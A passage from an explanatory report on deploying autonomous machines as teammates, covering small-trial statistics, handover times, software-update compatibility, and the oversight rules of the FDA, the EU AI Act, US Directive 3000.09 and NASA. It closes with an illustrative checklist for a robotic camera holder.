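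Dallas and colleagues conclude that simulation is a good substitute for real buildings when measuring performance. However, finding no significant difference between two groups of 14 does not show that they performed equally. Average security scores were 0.88 in the real buildings and 0.91 in the virtual ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 0.03 advantage for the real buildings to a 0.09 advantage for the virtual ones. The differences in strategy are also uncertain, because the researchers who sorted the interview comments knew which group each person was in. If the differences are real, a designer who relied on the simulation would build alerts for guards on patrol, although most real guards would be sitting at a screen.

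### Supervised field trials

Before people join a field trial, testers can run the machine alone to find out where it fails. They can then make sure that participants encounter those failures. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes such a solo run with Spot, a four-legged robot, in the outdoor area planned for the trial. Participants then supervised the robot as it explored, decided whether each alert required action, and marked a point on the map to guide it out of trouble.

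Testers can also leave a person at the controls. *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (2024) reports a study with six students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, in which software directed a human pilot in practice dogfights. The pilot can keep a bad instruction from leading to a bad maneuver. Ratings of how appropriately the software behaved varied with the difficulty of the opponent, so a trial against only easy opponents would have been misleading.

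Autonomy can increase from one session to the next. The test in which astronaut Jonny Kim directed robots from orbit was the fourth in a series, according to ESA's *Training robots from space* (2025). Some robots in earlier sessions needed full teleoperation. In the fourth, the robot Spot crossed the terrain by itself, while Kim guided a humanoid with a mix of direct control and preset commands.

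Robots and people came closer to depending on each other in a trial at White Sands, New Mexico, whose gypsum dunes resemble some on Mars. Aerospace America reports that three scientists marked areas of interest for a robot dog, which measured the soil at every step from the effort of its leg motors. The scientists used these measurements to decide where to look next, and the software suggested route changes. Ian Rankin, who led the work, said the robot and scientists understood the soil better together than individually. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the trial involved only three scientists.

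#### Army cadets and a robot dog

*Psychologists on a Mission* (2026) describes field research on how future US Army leaders interacted with robot teammates during large, realistic exercises. Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira give a fuller account of what appears to be the same project for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The 357 participating cadets were in summer training, and about three in four had never used a robot in an exercise. Researchers had a couple of minutes to explain the robot, Spot, and each platoon could use it or ignore it.

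Cadets gave Spot orders in ordinary speech, such as telling it to crouch behind a tree. A researcher steered it by remote control as if it had understood, as in other Wizard of Oz experiments. The graded exercise therefore did not depend on unreliable software, but it provides no evidence that a robot could follow such orders by itself.

The results depended on the mission. Some platoons on a quick raid left Spot behind, but many sent it ahead to scout buildings, climb stairs and clear rooms, and came to rely on it. Other cadets, who had to push through thick woods to attack an enemy vehicle, found Spot too noisy, too hesitant on rough ground and slower than they were, and abandoned it.

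Segars and Rovira write that Spot showed a capability to save lives, but the evidence is thin. Platoons chose whether to use the robot, so those that did may have differed from the rest, and the casualties it prevented were simulated. The failure in the woods is more informative, because a robot that cannot keep up with a platoon will not help it, however good its software is. Researchers could have predicted this failure by timing platoons on that route during the first stage, without taking a robot there.

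A platoon that leaves its robot behind makes one decision, however many cadets it has, so the 357 cadets also do not count as 357 independent tests.

Measuring a field exercise can disturb it, so the researchers at KHG's nuclear exercise used only informal conversations, notes, photographs and videos. Such records can show why an operator had trouble, but they are rarely enough to count reliably how often it happened.

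### Limited use with monitoring

In *Robots in the Moral Loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a field setting with an adviser, either a humanoid robot or a person. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. About half moved toward the adviser's recommendation, whether it came from the robot or the person, and most of those cadets moved again when they read the opposite recommendation. Every cadet had known the adviser for months, so the study cannot show whether a stranger's advice would have had less effect.

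Once a machine is in use, its users can report what goes wrong. *Army Reserve Researchers Conduct Comprehensive Study to Shape Next Generation Robotic Mule*, from the US military news service DVIDS, describes a survey of soldiers about a vehicle that carries their equipment. The researchers combined 80 responses into 48 data sets, one for each company, which DVIDS says exceeded "the threshold for statistical significance". No number of responses guarantees significance, which also depends on the size of the effect and how much the answers vary. The survey is useful for planning the next model, but opinions cannot replace a record of how often the vehicle failed.

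Monitoring has to continue because the work can change while the machine stays the same. The National Academies warn of concept drift, in which the relationship between a system's input and the correct output changes over time. Software trained to find targets in one region may do badly in another. A squadron that moves to a new region should therefore return to a supervised trial, even if its machine has worked well for a year.

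### What small trials prove

Suppose a machine succeeds in all of n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that still fits the result at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
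| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The robot that clipped and cut the tubes on all eight pig gallbladders could thus have a failure rate as high as 31%. A robot that failed in one operation out of ten would have a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight. Dividing the operation into its 17 tasks and counting 136 successes does not lower the bound for the whole operation. The bound for each task falls to 2.2%, but a robot that failed at that rate would still fail at least one task in 31% of operations.

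When some trials fail, the calculation gives a range of plausible success rates. Three of the four rabbit appendectomies succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. At the lower end, three or more successes in four attempts would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, three or fewer would be equally rare. The result shows that the operation is possible, but the range is too wide for a surgeon to tell a patient the odds of success.

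Showing that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 2,995 trials without a failure. A hospital that performed ten suitable operations a week would need almost six years to complete them. If one trial failed, the total required would rise to about 4,740.

These figures hold only for the conditions tested. Suppose a robot succeeds in 2,995 test operations, none of which involve heavy bleeding. If heavy bleeding occurs in 2% of real operations and the robot fails in half of those, its overall failure rate would be at least 1%, ten times the 0.1% bound. The figures also no longer hold after a major software update, because the earlier trials tested a different machine.

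Trials must also be independent. All four rabbit operations took place on one day with the same equipment, so a favorable camera position could have helped all of them. Testers have to fix the number of trials in advance, because a developer who restarts the count after each failure, without changing the machine, will eventually get eight successes in a row from almost any robot.

### What simulation and near misses can add

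Simulation can supply thousands of trials, including rare events such as heavy bleeding or a lost communications link, but the bound calculated from them applies to the simulator. To check whether it also holds in the field, testers can record the simulation's prediction for the next supervised trial and compare it with the result. If the simulation predicts five interventions in 100 operations and surgeons have to intervene 20 times, the thousands of simulated successes are weak evidence of how the system will perform in real operations.

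A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but didn't, often because someone stepped in. Near misses are more common than accidents, so testers can learn from them sooner. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous error in 12 of 100 supervised operations, and the surgeon corrects it every time. Based only on the lack of accidents, testers would estimate an accident rate of no more than about 3%. The near misses show that safety also depends heavily on the surgeon. Twelve corrections are too few to show how dependable the surgeon is, since by the same formula surgeons could be missing up to 22% of such errors.

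A simulation could help fill that gap. If surgeons caught all of 300 staged errors, the upper bound on the share they miss would fall to about 1%. Multiplying this by the robot's 12% error rate gives an upper bound of roughly 0.1% on the accident rate, which would otherwise take thousands of operations to show. The estimate holds only if staged errors are as hard to notice as real ones and surgeons stay as alert after months of routine as they were during the test.

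Near-miss data also depend on people reporting them. The National Academies recommend a repository in which users record erroneous, unusual and unexpected behavior. If reports fall, the machine may have improved or people may have stopped filing them, so testers should compare the reports with an automatic log of every time someone took over from the machine.

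## What must be in place before deployment

Before a hospital, squadron or crew depends on an autonomous teammate, its members need to agree on what the machine will do, who can overrule it and what happens when it fails. They also need joint training, records, a rule for software changes and named people who answer for harm. Binding rules cover only some of these requirements.

### A written role and an order of authority

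The written role should list the machine's tasks, the warnings it must give unprompted, what it needs from people and the conditions in which it must not act. It should allow the machine to act only in conditions tested in the trials. If a surgical robot's trials included no heavy bleeding, the surgeon should take over as soon as heavy bleeding starts.

According to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, teams work best when people can form accurate expectations of the AI and adjust its autonomy between phases of a task. The AI's role should therefore be defined separately for each phase. A drone might choose its own route to a search area but need approval to change course near other aircraft. The National Academies also recommend mapping which other work depends on an AI system, so that people know what else its failure would affect.

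Two people can give the machine conflicting orders, so the team needs to settle who may overrule whom, beyond a general statement that people are in charge. One workable rule is that anyone may stop the machine but only one named person may restart it. A nurse who sees a camera about to touch the bowel could then stop it without asking the surgeon.

In some cases the machine should be able to overrule a person, as the F-16's collision-avoidance system does when it takes control from the pilot. The team should write down every such case so that nobody first learns of one in an emergency.

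### Passing control to a person

A person who takes over has to do four things:

takeover time = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

The time people take to resume control from a machine can vary widely. In a driving simulator, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) found that drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control from an automated car. Planners should therefore design for slow handovers. If a team averages 3 seconds but sometimes needs 9, a machine that allows 4 seconds will sometimes give up control before anyone has taken over.

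Both sides also have to know who has control. Pilots confirm a handover aloud. One says "you have control", and the other answers "I have control". A machine needs an equally clear signal, especially when it takes control back.

The team must also decide what the machine does when its sensors or communications fail. Stopping is often safe for a camera but not for an airplane in flight. Any agreement on what a machine may do while out of contact should include a time limit and a safe place to go. Sensor failures can be harder to notice. If a surgical camera's picture freezes, the surgeon may keep cutting for a moment, thinking it is live, so the display has to show that the image is old.

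### Training, records and responsibility

Everyone who will work with the machine, including possible replacements, should train with it together. They need to practice handling its failures as well as normal work, so that they have experience taking over from it.

After an accident, investigators need to know what the machine sensed, what it did, which software version it was running and who had control. All the recordings must share one clock. A video of a camera touching tissue cannot show whether the surgeon or the software moved it. If the clocks on two logs differ by a few seconds, investigators could attribute the movement to the wrong one.

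Responsibility for harm should go to named people. For US national security work, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use of AI. But the person nearest the machine may take blame that belongs partly to the system's designers or owners, even if that person had little power to prevent the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. To avoid this, the team can divide responsibility according to what each party controls. A surgeon could answer for the decision to use a robot in an operation, a hospital manager for its maintenance and staff training, and the manufacturer for defects.

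### Software updates

The box-sorting game described earlier comes from *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), in which Bansal and colleagues showed that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make its team perform worse.

The researchers measured how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

Suppose the old version of the software is right in 80 of 100 cases. Its human partner knows which 80, follows its advice in those and solves the other 20 correctly alone, so the team makes no errors. The new version is right in 85 cases, but only 70 of them are among the original 80, so its compatibility is 70 ÷ 80, or 0.875. If the partner still follows the advice in the original 80 cases and solves the rest alone, the team now makes ten errors, although the software is more accurate.

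Bansal and colleagues also tested software that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. Ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. Penalizing new errors during training made updates more compatible but sometimes reduced their accuracy.

The 2019 game was much simpler than surgery or flying, but later research found that updated language models also get things wrong that their predecessors got right. In *MUSCLE*, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) reduced these errors by up to 40%. They measured models rather than teams, so their result does not show how quickly people notice the remaining errors.

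A rule for software changes should therefore require the developer to list new errors as well as report average accuracy. The team should then practice with the new version before relying on it, and be able to return to the old one. The National Academies add that organizations should track unintended effects of software changes on people's work and ask users for feedback after each update. Contracts can help enforce such a rule. The White House requires national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A hospital could ask its suppliers not to modify its systems without the same knowledge and approval from the hospital.

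### Approval of surgical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews surgical robots as medical devices. Many reach the market through a 510(k) filing, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. New kinds of device and those with the highest risk follow other routes. Because the route depends on risk and similarity to existing devices, a robot's level on the six-level autonomy scale does not decide which route it follows.

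Nonbinding FDA guidance recommends that manufacturers test critical tasks with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. A manufacturer could follow this advice by testing 15 surgeons and 15 nurses separately, without observing a whole team. The FDA also does not oversee surgeons' training, which it leaves to manufacturers, doctors and hospitals.

A manufacturer needs a new FDA clearance for a change to a cleared device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effects it expects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new filing. A hospital still has to check whether its surgeons' habits are safe with each new version.

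In the European Union, an independent organization called a notified body must assess most devices above the lowest risk class. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce errors in use by considering users' knowledge, training and working environment. The instructions must state any special training that users need. Neither this regulation nor the US rules require manufacturers to show that a surgical team coordinates well with the device.

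The EU's AI Act goes further on supervision. For high-risk systems, which include AI in devices that a notified body must assess, supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The organization using the system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. But the Act does not set a minimum time for intervention or a way to settle disputes between two supervisors. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The original start date was August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

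### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It dates from 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists January 2023 as its latest revision. In June 2026 the White House ordered another update within 90 days (by September 3) and a review every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July. The provisions below are from the 2023 text, so a program office should check them against any replacement.

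The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. Several of the conditions concern the people who will use the weapon:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
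- The controls must show which actions belong to the operator and which to the system, report the system's status, and include clear procedures for turning functions on and off.
- The armed services must certify that operators have been trained, and must review that training periodically.
- A weapon that cannot stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the attack or ask the operator for more input.

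A commander can exercise human judgment over an autonomous weapon by deciding beforehand when, where and why to use it. This judgment does not require manual control, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* points out.

The directive requires testers to confirm that a software update has not weakened critical safety features. An approved weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. An unchanged drone could therefore need a second review if the enemy were expected to use substantially different countermeasures.

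Many possible teammates fall outside these reviews. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, such as reconnaissance drones. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt from the senior review, and this exemption could cover a drone wingman whose pilot chooses every target. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not limit how many weapons one person may supervise, set a maximum takeover time, or specify whose order a machine should follow if two people disagree.

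People disagree about whether the directive should cover software that helps choose targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials apply the definition to the drone or missile, although the decision to strike may increasingly come from software that directs many of them. It proposes covering any agent, physical or not, that can select and engage targets by itself. This fits the directive's wording, which is based on what a system does, but it would still leave out programs that only suggest plans, such as those in the Air Force's planning experiments. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would go further and extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

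Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the reviews or to which weapons.

### NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft

Human-rating is NASA's process for certifying that a spacecraft is safe enough to carry people. The 2017 version of its *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* and the related technical standards are written for whole spacecraft rather than robot crew members, but they still limit what a machine on board may control.

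As a rule, neither a single failure nor a single mistaken crew action may cause a catastrophe on a spacecraft. The crew must be able to monitor and control the systems needed to prevent a catastrophe, and to override automation by hand unless switching to manual control would itself be catastrophic. Functions essential to survival must work without help from Earth. The spacecraft must supply data for investigating faults during and after the mission. Developers must also test the controls with people.

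These requirements cover overrides, failures and records well but contain little about teamwork. They do not specify how a machine should announce its next action, how the crew should tell it about a change of plan, or how the crew should practise using an update that arrives halfway to Mars. A spacecraft could be certified with an automated medical adviser aboard even if no one had tested whether the crew notices its wrong diagnoses.

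### When a person cannot intervene in time

All these rules rely partly on a person who can step in. Critics object that this person may have the authority to stop the machine but too little time to do so. On March 23, 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and a person had approved the attack. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognizing generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

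Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised a similar concern about the planned update to the weapons directive, asking the department how it would prevent autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets from causing friendly-fire incidents. Draft legislation in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require operators to keep a means of deactivating systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. An off switch is necessary, but it would not have given the Patriot crew more time or a better understanding of what they were seeing.

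A NATO working group, summarized by the National Academies, lists five conditions for meaningful control. A person needs freedom to choose, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, an adequate understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. The directive's 2023 text comes close to the time condition by requiring that operators of supervised weapons be able to intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it does not specify a number of seconds.

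Designers can sometimes create the missing time by slowing the machine down:

maximum speed = distance to possible harm ÷ slowest takeover time

If a surgical camera is 30 millimeters from tissue and the slowest surgeon takes 2 seconds to trigger a stop, the camera should move no faster than 15 millimeters per second. At 10 millimeters from tissue, the limit falls to 5 millimeters per second. The real limit must be lower, because the camera needs some distance to stop.

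A machine can also announce a movement before starting it, so that the supervisor can begin preparing to take over sooner. It can wait for approval before an irreversible action, such as cutting a vessel, and stop by itself when its sensor readings conflict. The National Academies note that people work more effectively when they are closely engaged, so giving the supervisor an active part in the task also helps. Each of these measures has a drawback. A slow camera delays the operation, and frequent requests for approval interrupt the surgeon.

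Some jobs leave no time for a human to intervene. The F-16's collision-avoidance system, for example, could not prevent a crash if it had to wait for approval. A machine in such a job has to be safe enough to act alone, and its developers should not count the human supervisor as a safeguard when they estimate the risk of an accident.

### A completed checklist for a robotic camera holder

The example below is for an imaginary robot that holds the camera during planned gallbladder removals, follows the instruments and chooses views based on the step of the operation. The times and speeds are illustrative, and a hospital would replace them with its own measurements.

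| Requirement | Entry for the camera holder | Check before the first patient |
|---|---|---|
| Written role | Keeps the working instrument in view, widens the view when tissue is moved aside, and reports a dirty lens or unfamiliar tissue. Excludes emergencies and heavy bleeding. | The trials covered every step in the role |
| Who may overrule whom | The surgeon directs the camera. Anyone in the team may stop it, but only the surgeon may restart it. The robot may refuse a movement that would press the camera into tissue. | Each team member stops it once in rehearsal |
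| Passing control | A pedal freezes the camera, and a tone confirms that the surgeon has control. The robot moves slowly enough to leave 2 seconds before contact. | Unannounced handovers, with the slowest time recorded |
| Failures | If smoke, blood or a frozen image hides the instruments, the robot holds still and gives a warning. If power fails, the arm stays in place until someone releases it by hand. | Staged failures, including a loss of power |
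| Joint training | Surgeon, assistant and nurse complete simulated operations together, some with robot errors. Junior surgeons keep practicing with a hand-held camera. | The whole team, including replacements, has finished the training |
| Records | Video, camera movements, commands, software version and who had control, all on one clock | Someone outside the team can reconstruct a staged error |
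| Responsibility | The surgeon answers for using the robot, a named manager for maintenance and training, and the manufacturer for defects | All three have accepted their part in writing |
| Software changes | No automatic updates. The manufacturer lists new errors, the team rehearses with the new version, and the old one remains available. | The contract includes these terms |

Joint training should also include time for each surgeon to adjust the robot. Colan and colleagues found that matching a robot to surgeons' preferences was a challenge in 20 of the 32 studies they reviewed, since preferences vary with training, experience and approach to the operation. The hospital would need to time handovers again after these adjustments, because a surgeon who prefers closer views leaves less distance between the camera and the tissue. If the team cannot reliably stop the robot in time, the hospital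 can turn off automatic movement and let the surgeon steer with a joystick.
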